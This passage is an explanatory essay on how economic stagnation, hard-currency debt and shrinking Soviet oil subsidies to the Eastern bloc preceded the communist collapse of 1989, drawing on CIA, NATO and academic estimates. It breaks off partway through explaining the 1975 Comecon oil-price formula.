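# Economic stagnation and hard-currency debt as preconditions of the Eastern bloc's collapse

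## The Eastern bloc's economies and why they needed Western money

In 1989 the communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania lost power within months of one another. These six states, the Soviet Union's allies in the Warsaw Pact, made up the Eastern bloc. Communist parties had ruled them since the 1940s and had survived earlier challenges. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and in 1968 they invaded Czechoslovakia to stop reforms that its own Communist Party had begun. In Poland a wave of strikes in 1980 forced the government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union. The following year the Polish authorities declared martial law, arrested Solidarity's leaders and banned the union. *Fall of Communism in Eastern Europe, 1989*, a US government history, says they acted under pressure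 from Moscow.

The Eastern bloc's governments knew how to survive a crisis, but they did not survive the one in 1989. When the Berlin Wall came down, the bloc owed Western governments and banks $90 billion, according to the historian Fritz Bartel in an interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *U.S. foreign policy, Cold War history, and history of capitalism* (2024). Bartel at first could not understand why communists would borrow from capitalists, or why capitalists would lend to them. Much of the explanation lies in how the bloc's economies worked. Whether the debt helped bring down the governments is harder to answer.

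### The events of 1989

Poland went first, with talks between the government and Solidarity opening on 6 February. By 5 April they had agreed to hold elections. The Communist Party and its allies would keep 65 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and voters would freely elect the rest, along with all 100 members of a new Senate. According to the Wilson Center's chronology, Solidarity won 92 Senate seats and 160 of the 161 open Sejm seats on 4 June. It won all but one of the remaining seats in a run-off two weeks later. On 24 August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister, the first non-communist to lead a government in the bloc since the 1940s.

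Hungary's ruling party gave up its monopoly on power. Its Central Committee endorsed a multiparty system in February, and on 2 May the country began removing the barbed wire on its border with Austria. On 10 September the government announced that it would no longer stop East Germans from crossing there. The party dissolved itself on 7 October and re-formed as a socialist party under a new name.

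The open border hurt East Germany most, since its citizens now had a way out to the West. Those who stayed began to march, and on 9 October about 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig. The local party leaders refused to attack them. Eight days later Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had to resign. His successor, Egon Krenz, authorised secret talks with West Germany on 31 October, hoping to trade freer travel for emergency loans. Then, on 9 November, a reporter asked the party spokesman Günter Schabowski when new travel rules would take effect. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Introductory Essay*, Schabowski had not read them carefully and answered "from now". The Berlin Wall opened that night.

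The Indiana University Libraries chronology dates the fall of Bulgaria's Todor Zhivkov, party leader since 1954, to the next day. In Czechoslovakia, riot police attacked marchers in Prague on 17 November, and larger demonstrations and a general strike followed. The party leadership resigned on 24 November, and a mostly non-communist government took office on 10 December. The playwright Václav Havel, who had still been in prison in May, became president on 29 December.

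Romania's regime was the last to fall and the only one to fall with bloodshed. Security forces fired on demonstrators in Timișoara on 17 December. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled Bucharest on the 22nd and was executed by firing squad on the 25th. He had announced in April that Romania had paid off its foreign debt ahead of schedule, which complicates any explanation of the collapse based on debt.

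### How a planned economy worked

All six countries took their economic system from the Soviet Union. *Comecon Monetary Mechanisms* (Faudot, Marinova and Nenovsky, 2022) lists its main parts as state ownership of the means of production, binding plans, and state monopolies on foreign trade and foreign currency.

The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) describes how the Soviet Union, the model for the bloc's other planned economies, produced its annual plan. Party leaders set general guidelines, sometimes with output targets for a few key goods. The planning committee, Gosplan, turned these into physical targets, such as tonnes of steel, for goods that made up about 80 percent of the value of industrial production. It split the targets among the ministries and the Soviet republics, which passed them down to factories. Long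 bargaining followed over how much each factory would produce and what supplies it needed.

Gosplan then checked the plan by drawing up a "material balance" for each good, with planned output on one side and users' needs on the other. If steel came up short, planners could order more of it, cut somebody's allocation, import the difference, or demand that users waste less. But making more steel takes more coal and electricity, so correcting one balance upset others, and correcting those upset still more. The CIA thought that Gosplan probably dealt only with the initial effects.

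The state fixed prices and kept basic goods cheap as a matter of policy, so shortages led to queues rather than higher prices. Money mostly recorded decisions already made in the plan. A factory with cash in its account still needed an allocation to get steel, and a factory that lost money could usually count on the state to cover the loss, an expectation economists call the soft budget constraint. Managers had to meet output targets, so they kept making what the plan called for whether or not anyone wanted it. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Economies in Transition* describes the result as too much of some goods and too little of others.

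### Why the state could not create dollars

Planners dealt with foreign trade last. They listed the imports the country needed and could not make itself, then planned enough exports to pay for them. Faudot and colleagues quote the economist Jozef Wilczynski, who wrote that planners saw exports as a sacrifice of domestic production. The import list tended to be long because the drive to industrialise created a constant demand for machinery and raw materials.

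Much of the bloc's trade stayed inside Comecon, the organisation through which the Soviet Union and its allies exchanged goods at agreed prices from 1949. Members traded mainly in pairs and tried to keep each pair's trade balanced. The Soviet Union supplied oil and gas for less than the world price and took manufactured goods in return. From 1964 members kept their accounts in transferable rubles, which could not be used to buy anything outside Comecon. Because most trade remained bilateral, a country with a surplus from trade with one member could not easily spend it on another's goods.

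The Eastern bloc had to pay for Western machinery in hard currency, meaning money that sellers accept in world trade, such as dollars or West German marks. The bloc's own currencies were not accepted in this way. Garvy (1977), in *Banking and the Foreign Sector*, called the Soviet ruble "strictly an internal currency", and Soviet law kept foreigners from acquiring tradable claims in rubles. The official exchange rate hardly mattered, because contracts with Western firms were in dollars or another convertible currency. The industrial economies of the West had lifted most of their own controls on buying currency for trade by about the end of the 1950s. The planned economies never began to lift theirs, which Eichengreen, Reis and Braga de Macedo, in *Introduction*, treat as a consequence of suppressing the market.

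A West German firm that held Polish zlotys would want to spend them on Polish goods, but the plan had already allocated those goods. Letting foreigners buy whatever they liked with zlotys would have upset the plan's material balances. If they couldn't spend zlotys freely, foreigners had little reason to want them.

Eastern bloc governments had almost total command of their factories, but that did not guarantee them hard currency. Poland's leaders could order a shipyard to build another ship and print zlotys to pay the workers, but they could not print dollars or order anyone in Hamburg to buy the ship. Apart from gifts, a country gets hard currency by selling goods or services to people who have it, by selling gold, or by borrowing. The Soviet Union was the largest gold producer outside South Africa and could sell gold after a bad harvest, but its allies had no comparable supply.

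That left exports, which central planning hindered. Garvy thought the main problem was a shortage of goods that could be sold for convertible money, and that the techniques of payment were a minor one. A Soviet factory delivered its export quota to a state trading organisation, so a sale abroad was no different to it from a sale at home. World prices and foreign customers' complaints never reached the factory, so it had little reason to improve quality. By the 1970s several of the smaller socialist states were trying to loosen this arrangement by letting some important enterprises deal directly with foreign buyers and letting exporters keep part of the hard currency they earned.

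Planners accounted for the two kinds of money separately. Faudot and colleagues reproduce the layout of a foreign exchange plan for 1983, denominated in Bulgarian levs, in which every line, from tourism to loan repayments, has one column for socialist currency and another for non-socialist currency. Planners could not use a surplus in socialist currency to pay Western banks.

Borrowing filled the gap for a while, but lenders wanted to be repaid in hard currency. To repay them, a government had to find more to sell in the West or make its own people consume less. One way to cut consumption was to raise prices. Higher meat prices in Poland helped because Poles bought less meat, which left more to export; the extra zlotys were worthless to foreign banks. A sudden rise in Polish food prices helped to set off the strikes from which Solidarity emerged in 1980.

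### How much the bloc owed

Economists commonly measure a country's debt as gross or net. Gross debt is everything the country owes abroad in hard currency. Net debt subtracts its hard-currency assets, which for these states were mainly deposits in Western banks. To measure how heavy the burden is, economists use the debt-service ratio, which is the interest and repayments due in a year divided by that year's hard-currency exports. Gross and net debt don't show this burden because a country with large exports can carry a large debt.

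The United States delegation to NATO estimated all three for the end of 1979 in *Estimating Soviet Bloc Debt* (NATO, 1980), using exports to non-communist countries to measure hard-currency earnings.

| Country | Gross debt, $ billion | Net debt, $ billion | Debt-service ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 21.1 | 20.0 | 92% |
| East Germany | 10.1 | 8.4 | 54% |
| Hungary | 8.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
| Romania | 7.0 | 6.7 | 22% |
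| Bulgaria | 4.5 | 3.7 | 38% |
| Czechoslovakia | 4.0 | 3.1 | 22% |

The payments Poland owed its creditors came to $92 of every $100 it earned from exports outside the communist world, so it could keep buying from the West on any scale only by borrowing more. Although Bulgaria had little more than half of Hungary's debt, its burden was heavier by this measure because it earned much less from these exports.

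These figures are rough estimates. The bloc's governments published nothing about their financial position with the West, so the Americans estimated it from what Western banks reported to the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, a bank for central banks. They had to guess the amount of supplier credit that never passed through a bank and the amount of lending that was counted twice. West German banks left their business with East Germany out of these reports, so the East German figure is probably less reliable than most.

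The six gross debts add up to $54.7 billion. Bartel's figure of $90 billion for 1989 may not cover exactly the same obligations, but it is clear enough that total debt rose, though the trend varied by country. *The Eastern European external debt situation* (1991) reports that Poland and Hungary were still the most indebted members of Comecon in the late 1980s, and that the debt position of Bulgaria, until then a cautious borrower, worsened quickly in 1987 and 1988. Romania was cutting its imports from the West, by 30 percent in 1987 alone.

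### Why official growth figures ran high

The main measure of growth that the bloc's governments published was net material product, the value of the goods an economy produces minus the materials used up and the wear on machinery. It included services tied directly to goods, such as freight, but left out most others, including health care, education and public administration. Western countries used gross domestic product, which counts those services. Rangelova (2006), in *Experience with Different Methodologies for National Income Accounting*, notes that the difference hampered comparisons between East and West.

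The CIA's paper traces most of the upward bias in official growth figures to prices. (Leaving out services does not by itself make growth look faster.) Managers had to meet targets, many of them set in value terms. Suppose a plant makes 100 lathes at 1,000 rubles each. The next year it alters the design slightly, has the lathe approved as a new product at 1,100 rubles, and makes 100 again. Official output has risen by 10 percent, but the plant has made no more lathes than the year before. This disguised inflation was worst in machinery, where products were complicated and hard to compare from year to year.

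The other source was double counting. Gross industrial output counted coal used in steelmaking once as coal, again as part of the steel, and a third time if another factory used the steel. The growth rate was about right as long as the amount of double counting held steady, but too high when it increased. Net material product subtracts materials and so avoids this error, but disguised inflation can still distort it.

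Official growth figures could be well above what physical output justified. In 1977 the Soviet Union reported industrial growth of 5.7 percent against a plan of 5.6 percent, and all but two industrial ministries met their plans. Yet more than two-thirds of the individual products whose output the authorities reported fell short of target. Most of the CIA's evidence is Soviet, but it cites work by the economist Thad Alton that found the same upward bias in several East European countries. So when official growth in the bloc slowed, actual growth was probably even weaker.

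### Two readings of the collapse

On one reading, slow growth and hard-currency debt were a precondition of the collapse in 1989, a lasting condition that made it likely without fixing its date. Governments in that position would sooner or later have met a crisis they could not survive. Bartel goes further, concluding from the archives of the International Monetary Fund that "pressures of economic discipline", meaning austerity, caused the revolutions.

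On the other reading, economic problems affected only the timing of the collapse, helping to bring it about in 1989 rather than later. Communist rule in the bloc had rested on the threat of Soviet force, and once the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew that threat, the governments would have fallen regardless of their debts.

The historian Padraic Kenney asks why people in the bloc who had put up with queues and bad food for decades would suddenly revolt over them, which seems to favour this second view. This is a good objection to the idea that hardship drove crowds into the streets, but a much weaker one to the idea that debt constrained governments by leaving them with little to offer their citizens and a strong reason to keep their creditors friendly. Krenz was looking for West German loans nine days before the Wall opened. Ceaușescu, who owed the West almost nothing, ordered his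 forces to shoot but still fell from power.

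## Why growth slowed

Growth in the Eastern bloc had been slowing for more than a decade before 1989. Brus reports in *East European Economies Facing the Eighties* that the six countries' combined national income rose by less than 4 percent a year from 1976 to 1980, the lowest rate since the communists took power. Their plans had called for almost 7 percent. Poland's economy nearly collapsed at the end of the decade, but even without Poland the figure was only about 4.5 percent. Planners in the other five countries did not expect a recovery, and their growth targets for 1981 to 1985 were about a fifth lower than the growth achieved from 1976 to 1980.

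Growth varied widely between countries. Nuti (1984), in *Economic Crisis in Eastern Europe*, puts it at about 6 percent a year in Bulgaria and 4 percent in East Germany. But in 1981 Romania grew by 2.1 percent, Hungary by 1.8 and Czechoslovakia by 0.2, while Poland's national income fell by 15 percent.

### Official and recalculated growth

Official figures overstated growth, so Thad Alton and other researchers in New York recalculated the national income of several bloc countries from data on physical output. *Why did socialist economies fail?* (Vonyó and Klein 2019) compares official growth in net material product with recalculated growth in GDP for three of these countries. The table gives average annual growth in percent.

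| Country and series | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, official | 7.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Czechoslovakia, recalculated | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Hungary, official | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Hungary, recalculated | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Poland, official | 7.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Poland, recalculated | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

In the recalculated series, growth had been falling since the 1960s, which suggests that these economies were using up their sources of growth. In the official series, growth stayed above 4 percent through the 1970s and then collapsed, which would instead point to a shock around 1980.

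### Adding labour and capital

In the 1950s the bloc's governments expanded their economies in a fairly simple way, by moving people off farms, where many had too little to do, and building factories for them to work in. Farming's share of Polish GDP fell from almost 50 percent in 1950 to 24 percent in 1980. Economists call growth of this kind extensive, meaning that it comes from using more labour and capital rather than from using them better.

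Growth accounting separates these two sources of growth. Vonyó and Klein use the standard identity:

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Capital means buildings and machinery, and labour means total hours worked. Productivity is the growth that capital and labour don't explain, so it includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the data. The weights add up to one, on the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output. In a market economy, economists can estimate the weight on capital from its share of national income. Planned economies had no market price for capital, so Vonyó and Klein assume a weight of 0.4 and check that productivity growth stays positive with 0.3 or 0.5.

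All of the slowdown in Hungary's growth between the 1970s and the 1980s came from capital and labour inputs. In the 1970s the capital stock grew by 3.4 percent a year and hours worked fell by 0.2 percent. With weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, the inputs contributed 1.36 − 0.12 = 1.24 percentage points to annual growth. GDP grew by 2.4 percent, which leaves 1.16 points for productivity. In the 1980s capital grew by only 1.3 percent a year and hours fell by 1.6 percent, so the inputs contributed 0.52 − 0.96 = −0.44 points. GDP still grew by 0.9 percent, which means productivity grew by 1.34 percent, slightly faster than before.

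Between the 1950s and the 1970s, annual productivity growth fell from 2.8 to 1.0 percent in Czechoslovakia, from 2.4 to 1.2 percent in Hungary and from 3.0 to 1.2 percent in Poland. By the same calculation, this accounts for most of the slowdown in all three countries over those years. The bloc therefore seems to have slowed twice, first because productivity growth weakened and then, after 1980, because growth in inputs did.

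The result for the 1980s is weaker for Czechoslovakia than for the other two countries. Vonyó and Klein assume that Czechoslovakia lost 5 percent of its working hours to strikes in 1989, which seems high because mass protests there began only in mid-November. Without that assumption, productivity accounts for about two-thirds of the Czechoslovak slowdown in their formula. Poland's figures include the same assumption, but inputs still account for most of the Polish slowdown without it.

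Extensive growth had to run out eventually. A country can move its peasants into factories only once, and as Brus points out, the people still on the farms by the late 1970s were more costly to move. Population growth was also slowing. Adding capital without adding workers brings diminishing returns, since a second machine per worker raises output by less than the first. Brus found that each extra unit of national income required more and more investment, partly because miners and drillers had to work deposits that were harder to reach.

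Governments also reduced the supply of labour by shortening the working week, giving mothers generous leave and letting women retire early. These measures were popular, but together with falling employment they helped reduce total hours worked in Hungary and Poland in the 1980s.

### Soft budgets and shortage

An economy that has run out of spare workers can still grow by raising output per worker. The best-known explanation of why planned economies were bad at this is Hungarian economist János Kornai's idea of the soft budget constraint. A firm that nobody will rescue has a hard budget constraint and must cut its spending or close when it loses money. The state can soften the constraint with subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap loans. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) describes the constraint as softer the more likely managers think a rescue is.

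A manager who expects the state to rescue the firm has little reason to care about prices. If the price of steel doubles, a firm with a hard budget looks for ways to use less, while a firm with a soft budget orders the same amount and leaves the state to pay. Since its demand is limited only by what the planners will give it, it asks for more steel, workers and machines than it needs. When every firm does this, shortages persist however much the economy produces.

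Shortage then causes more shortage. Managers whose suppliers have let them down keep extra stocks, which leaves less for everyone else. A factory that lacks one component may have to stop work, leaving its customers short too. Nuti called this a "supply multiplier" and thought it grew as economies became more complex. Meanwhile, firms tried to start as many investment projects as they could. Nuti described resources spread over a growing number of unfinished projects, and expensive imported machinery left uninstalled in Poland and Czechoslovakia.

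Innovation also suffers, because a firm whose customers will take anything they can get does not need a better product to keep them. Changing the product is risky too, since it interrupts production and may cause the manager to miss the output target.

The state could not solve these problems by refusing to pay, because it could not credibly promise to refuse. Maskin and Xu (2001) explain this commitment problem in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*. Suppose a ministry approves a plant that should cost 60 million and be worth 80 million. Once the 60 million is spent, the manager reports that finishing the plant will take another 40 million. The ministry would never have approved a plant that cost 100 million. But it can't get the 60 million back, and another 40 million now buys a plant worth 80 million, so it pays. Managers know this in advance, so they have good reason to understate their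 costs.

Energy use is a common piece of evidence for this account. After world oil prices jumped in 1973, energy use per person kept growing in Comecon, by 3.2 percent a year between 1974 and 1978, but fell slightly in developed market economies. By the end of the decade, according to Nuti, Comecon countries used about twice as much energy per unit of output as the industrial West. Nuti sees this as a clear sign of growing inefficiency. Vonyó and Klein disagree. They argue that energy-intensive technology made sense because energy inside Comecon remained cheap until the late 1970s. I think they have a point, because we can't judge how firms respond to prices by looking at firms that never faced the higher price.

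A bigger problem for Kornai's theory is that budgets were soft in the 1950s too, when growth was fast, so something else must have changed. Spare farm labour may have hidden the waste until that labour ran out. Or planning mistakes may have done more damage as economies made more kinds of goods with longer supply chains. Some economic historians add that central planning suited mass production but not the more flexible methods that replaced it. These explanations would all fit a gradual loss of productivity growth before 1980, but they do much less to explain why investment then fell so sharply.

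### The fall in investment

Vonyó and Klein argue that the bloc invested much less than official statistics showed, and that the exaggeration grew over time. Disguised inflation raised the figures for new machinery as well as those for output. Statisticians also counted staff training, research and stocks of goods as investment, and sometimes made up figures to balance the accounts. Economists used to think that the bloc invested a great deal and got little for it. Nuti gives investment shares of 30 to 40 percent of national income by the mid-1970s, with a peak of 45 percent in Poland in 1975.

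These errors can make productivity look worse than it was. Official statistics show Hungary's capital stock growing by 3.9 percent a year in the 1980s. If growth accounting uses that figure, and the number of people employed instead of hours worked, estimated productivity falls by almost 0.4 percent a year instead of rising by 1.3 percent. Earlier researchers corrected the official output figures downwards but kept the official capital figures, so they found a collapse in productivity that Vonyó and Klein think was partly illusory.

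To get better figures, Vonyó and Klein estimated construction from the supply of building materials. For machinery up to the mid-1960s, they used estimates based on domestic production and net imports. For later years, they subtracted consumption, defence, research and construction from total domestic spending and treated the remainder as machinery. These later estimates are less certain because any error in the other items carries over into the machinery figure.

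They then calculated the capital stock year by year, subtracting wear and adding new investment. By 1989 Poland was no longer replacing its machinery as fast as it wore out. The country had machinery worth 805.3 billion zlotys at the end of 1988, in 1971 prices. Over the next year 7.5 percent of it, or 60.4 billion, wore out, and only 42.5 billion of new machinery was installed, leaving 787.4 billion.

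The next table shows capital growth in the 1980s and how far investment in 1989 had fallen from its 1970s peak. The figures for the fall in investment come from Vonyó and Klein's yearly estimates.

| Country | Capital growth a year, official | Capital growth a year, revised | Fall in machinery investment | Fall in construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 4.3% | 1.8% | 3% | none |
| Hungary | 3.9% | 1.3% | 32% | 23% |
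| Poland | 6.4% | 1.1% | 56% | 29% |

Czechoslovakia's small fall hides a deep slump. Its machinery investment dropped by almost half between 1977 and 1984 and then recovered.

*The jockey, horse and racetrack revisited* (Grieveson, Holzner and Jovanović, 2024), a study from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, reached a similar conclusion from different data, a breakdown of national income in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. In all five countries, accumulation, which is investment plus additions to stocks, grew more slowly in each decade than in the one before, and in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland it shrank in the 1980s. Private consumption in East Germany and Poland, by contrast, grew faster in the 1970s than in the 1960s. In Hungary, the only country with a full breakdown of GDP over a long period, every kind of spending slowed in the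 1980s, but investment slowed by far the most and fell every year from 1980 to 1985.

Governments with foreign debts, whose cost rose with Western interest rates, had to import less and export more, which left less to use at home. In the 1950s they would have cut consumption, but by 1980 they were afraid to, so they protected consumption and housing where they could. Czechoslovakia and Hungary also spent heavily on nuclear power stations to reduce their need for imported fuel. Machinery was the easiest thing left to cut. As Brus observed at the time, protecting consumption while growth slows means cutting investment, which slows growth further. The cuts also meant fewer modern Western machines, so they probably caused some of the damage to productivity.

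### The countries that reformed

Grieveson and colleagues found that Hungary and Yugoslavia, which had both loosened central planning, grew no faster in the 1970s and 1980s than the more centralised economies, and if anything grew more slowly. Hungary had replaced most binding plan targets with indirect controls from 1968, and Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Warsaw Pact, had moved further from the Soviet model. Their slow growth suggests that central planning was not the main problem.

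One explanation is that the reforms did not go far enough. Prices became a little more flexible and managers gained some freedom, but the state still covered firms' losses. Grieveson and colleagues suggest that a half-reformed economy could work even worse than a planned one, because it weakened the planners' control without creating a real market. Both countries also had very heavy debt payments in the 1980s, which could have held back growth regardless of their reforms. With only two reformers, it is hard to tell these explanations apart, but the two countries' record counts against the idea that modest reforms would have restored growth.

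### Heat and harvests

Bad weather may also have contributed to the slowdown. In 1972 and 1975, spring and summer temperatures in the region were almost 1.5°C above the 1940–2024 average, and grain harvests were between 13 and 27 percent below their average for the 1970s and 1980s. Grieveson and colleagues tested the connection with regressions on eight countries, the six in the Eastern bloc plus the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, for roughly 1969 to 1989. They controlled for changes in the area sown, lasting differences between countries, and anything that affected all eight in the same year. The last control makes the test quite strict, because it also removes the effect of a heatwave that hits every country equally.

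A one-degree hotter August was associated with a grain harvest about 1.2 million tonnes smaller. The August result was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) in three of the four versions of the regression that used monthly temperatures. No month from January to July had a significant result. When the researchers used whole seasons instead, spring heat had a significant effect in three of four versions and summer heat in none.

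They also compared harvests with economic growth. An extra 100 kilograms of grain per person went with roughly one percentage point more growth in national income, and the result was significant in seven of eight versions. Trade may explain part of this. Western buyers took the bloc's grain more readily than its machinery, so a poor harvest reduced a country's hard-currency earnings and could also force it to import grain. A 1981 study by the Vienna institute for the World Bank attributed more than a third of Poland's $20 billion debt at the end of 1979 to Western grain.

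I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. Most of the other coefficients were not significant, including most of those for capital and population, which ought to matter for growth. The temperature data are also rough, since Ukraine stands in for the whole Soviet Union, even though Soviet grain also came from Russia and Kazakhstan, and modern Germany stands in for East Germany. Because the regressions measure harvests in tonnes, the Soviet Union probably strongly influences the results. Part of the link between harvests and growth is also arithmetic, since grain is part of national income.

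Even if the estimates are right, they explain bad years better than a long slowdown. The 1970s and 1980s were cooler than the long-term average, and the two worst heatwaves came before most of the slowdown. Poor harvests probably did more to increase the bloc's debt than to reduce its long-run growth.

### Could slow growth have continued?

Growth also fell in the main Western economies after the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979, and again when American interest rates rose. In the data that Grieveson and colleagues use, Hungary and Yugoslavia mostly grew faster than the United States and the world as a whole until the early 1980s. So a slowdown in the 1970s is not in itself evidence that planning had failed.

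The two halves of Europe differed more in how they recovered. By 1986 the recession in Western Europe was largely over, while much of the East was still struggling, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *GDP in Eastern Europe*. Poland's economy improved slightly in the mid-1980s and then worsened again. Vonyó and Klein compare Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland with Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which were closer to them in income than West Germany was. The southern countries invested a larger share of their income than the communist countries in every period except the 1970s. In the 1980s the southern economies grew strongly, while investment in the three communist countries fell.

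People who think the system was failing can point to this gap and to the long decline in productivity growth before 1980. Yegor Gaidar, an economist who led Russia's market reforms in the 1990s, argued that a system built for earlier conditions could not have stayed stable in the 1970s and 1980s. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich argued instead that the Soviet economy was slow but viable until its leaders destroyed it by trying to reform it. Grieveson and colleagues blame a mixture of the system, the world economy and bad policy.

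In the three countries with the best data, I see little sign that the economy was bound to break down by 1989. GDP and productivity both grew over the 1980s as a whole, though Poland's GDP per person fell. Vonyó and Klein point out that Latin America, which had market economies and large foreign debts, went through a similar decade of low investment and lost growth. That makes debt a better explanation than planning for the sharp drop after 1980. But planning helped make the debt so damaging. A country whose factories could not sell enough in the West had to repay its loans largely by importing less, so it went without the machinery it needed to sell more.

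Czechoslovakia's economy also grew slowly, but the country had borrowed little in the 1970s and did not have to cut as deeply as more indebted countries. By 1989 its machinery investment was almost back to its earlier peak, and its economy had grown faster over the 1980s than Hungary's or Poland's. Its communist leaders still resigned fifteen days after the Berlin Wall opened.

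## Soviet support and its withdrawal

Czechoslovakia had borrowed little from the West, but it depended on the Soviet Union for almost all its oil. It imported 19.7 million tons in 1980, 19.2 million of them from the Soviet Union, according to the CIA's *USSR-Eastern Europe* (1986). Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary and Poland also got most of their imported oil from the Soviet Union, at Comecon's low prices. Romania had its own wells and paid world prices for the little Soviet oil it bought. The Soviet army had also kept communist governments in power in 1953, 1956 and 1968. Both kinds of support weakened in the 1980s, just as the bloc's Western debts became hard to pay.

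### Cheap oil and expensive machinery

In 1984 fuels made up 54 percent of Soviet exports to the bloc, and machinery made up 55 percent of Soviet imports from it. The allies gained if they bought oil below world prices or sold their machines above them. In a hypothetical example, Comecon prices oil at 100 rubles a ton and a Hungarian machine tool at 10,000 rubles, so Hungary gets 100 tons of oil for the tool. If the tool would sell for only $8,000 in the West, where oil costs $200 a ton, the proceeds would buy 40 tons. The subsidy is the other 60 tons, worth $12,000 at Western prices.

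Crane (1988), in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe*, explains why the Soviet Union overpaid for the bloc's machines. Negotiators started from the prices of Western firms such as Siemens, but had no good way to work out the discount for the bloc's machines, which tended to be less reliable. The Soviet negotiators worked for trade organisations, so they never had to use the machines, and some reportedly accepted gifts of wine and appliances. Soviet factories were so short of equipment that they took what arrived.

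Soviet leaders probably never knew what the machinery was costing them, but the oil subsidy was easy to calculate. On 26 March 1981 Ivan Arkhipov, a deputy prime minister, gave the figures for Poland to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, according to minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Supplying Poland with oil, gas & iron ore* (2016). Poland was getting 13 million tons at 90 rubles a ton when the world price was 170, a subsidy of just over a billion rubles. Arkhipov pointed out that the Soviet Union could have sold the oil for hard currency.

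### The dispute over the subsidy

The best-known estimates of the Soviet subsidy come from the economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous. They divided Soviet trade into six groups of goods, such as fuels, machinery and food. For each group, they calculated an exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar by comparing the prices in the Soviet Union's trade with socialist countries to those in its trade with non-socialist countries. They used these rates to convert all Soviet trade with the bloc into dollars. If the trade balanced in rubles, they counted any Soviet surplus in dollars as the subsidy.

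Crane estimates that the subsidy totaled $110 billion in 1984 dollars from 1970 to 1984, though his yearly estimates add up to $118 billion. It rose from $1.8 billion in 1972 to a peak of $15.6 billion in 1981. The table, also in 1984 dollars, shows how unevenly the subsidy fell.

| Country | 1972, $ million | 1981, $ million | Total per person, 1970–82, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 959 | 4,059 | 1,770 |
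| Bulgaria | −110 | 2,782 | 1,710 |
| Czechoslovakia | 380 | 3,534 | 1,440 |
| Hungary | 114 | 1,653 | 980 |
| Poland | 367 | 3,234 | 530 |
| Romania | 70 | 289 | 80 |

Most of the criticism concerns the exchange rate for machinery. The economist Raimund Dietz checked what the rates implied for Soviet terms of trade, the ratio of export prices to import prices. If the rates were right, trading with the bloc at world prices would have improved Soviet terms of trade much more than trade with the West did. That is implausible because energy made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West. Crane therefore treats the Marrese and Vaňous figures as an upper limit.

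Dietz's own estimates are much lower than those of Marrese and Vaňous. In a table in *Soviet Foreign Policy and the Revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe*, by Asmus, Brown and Crane, Dietz's figure is about half of the Marrese and Vaňous figure for 1974 and 15 percent of it for 1978. These proportions are rough because the table labels both series as rubles, but its later Marrese and Vaňous figures are identical to those Crane gives in dollars. Marrese and Vaňous's estimate for 1984 suggests that the critics have a point. By then the bloc was paying about the world price for Soviet oil, yet they still found a subsidy of $10.7 billion, so a large part of it must have come from how they valued machinery.

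Economists also disagreed about why the subsidy existed. Marrese and Vaňous thought the Soviet Union was buying allegiance and paid more to countries that supplied more of it. Josef Brada objected that they did not specify how much allegiance the Soviet Union wanted, or when it would pay more. Crane thought it strange that payments to Poland did not rise faster than payments to quieter allies in 1980 and 1981, when Polish loyalty was most in doubt.

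Brada and Franklyn Holzman argued instead that energy was bound to be cheaper relative to machines in Comecon than in the rest of the world, because Comecon was a partly closed market with plenty of energy and little capital. Crane tested this with a regression on the six countries from 1970 to 1982 and found that those with more capital per worker and less energy of their own received larger subsidies per person. But both theories predict large subsidies for East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which were the most industrial countries in the bloc and the two that bordered West Germany.

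The CIA agreed with Brada and Holzman, calling the subsidies a more or less automatic result of what each country traded. If so, Soviet leaders could not easily direct this support to whichever government was in trouble. But they could change the price of oil, as they did in 1975.

### The 1975 price formula

Until 1975, Comecon fixed prices for each five-year plan at the average world prices of the previous five years. Prices for 1971 to 1975 therefore reflected the cheap oil of the late 1960s. When the world oil price tripled between 1973 and 1974, the price the allies paid hardly changed.

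In January 1975 Comecon's executive committee changed the pricing rule so that, from 1976, prices would be recalculated every year using the average for the previous five years. For 1975 it used the average for 1972 to 1974, abandoning the agreed prices a year early. NATO's *Price Policy in COMECON Intra-Bloc Trade* reports that the Soviet Union's allies heard about the change only at the end of 1974. According to NATO's analysts, the Soviet Union wanted its allies to pay more towards developing its oil and mineral deposits because they had been reluctant to invest in them.

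Crane lists the prices that followed, in rubles per ton.

| Year | Comecon oil price | World oil price | Comecon price as share of world price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 18.1 | 60.7 | 30% |
| 1975 | 33.8 | 63.5 | 53% |
| 1977 | 46.9 | 73.7 | 64% |
| 1978 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 81% |
| 1979 | 63.6 | 93.4 | 68% |
| 1980 | 74.7 | 159.7 | 47% |
| 1981 | 95.0 | 192.5 | 49% |
| 1982 | 117.4 | 179.4 | 65% |
| 1983 | 138.8 | 159.5 | 87% |

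The world price peaked in 1981 and then fell, but the allies' price went on rising by more than 20 rubles a year. The formula explains why. The price for 1982 was the average of world prices from 1977 to 1981:

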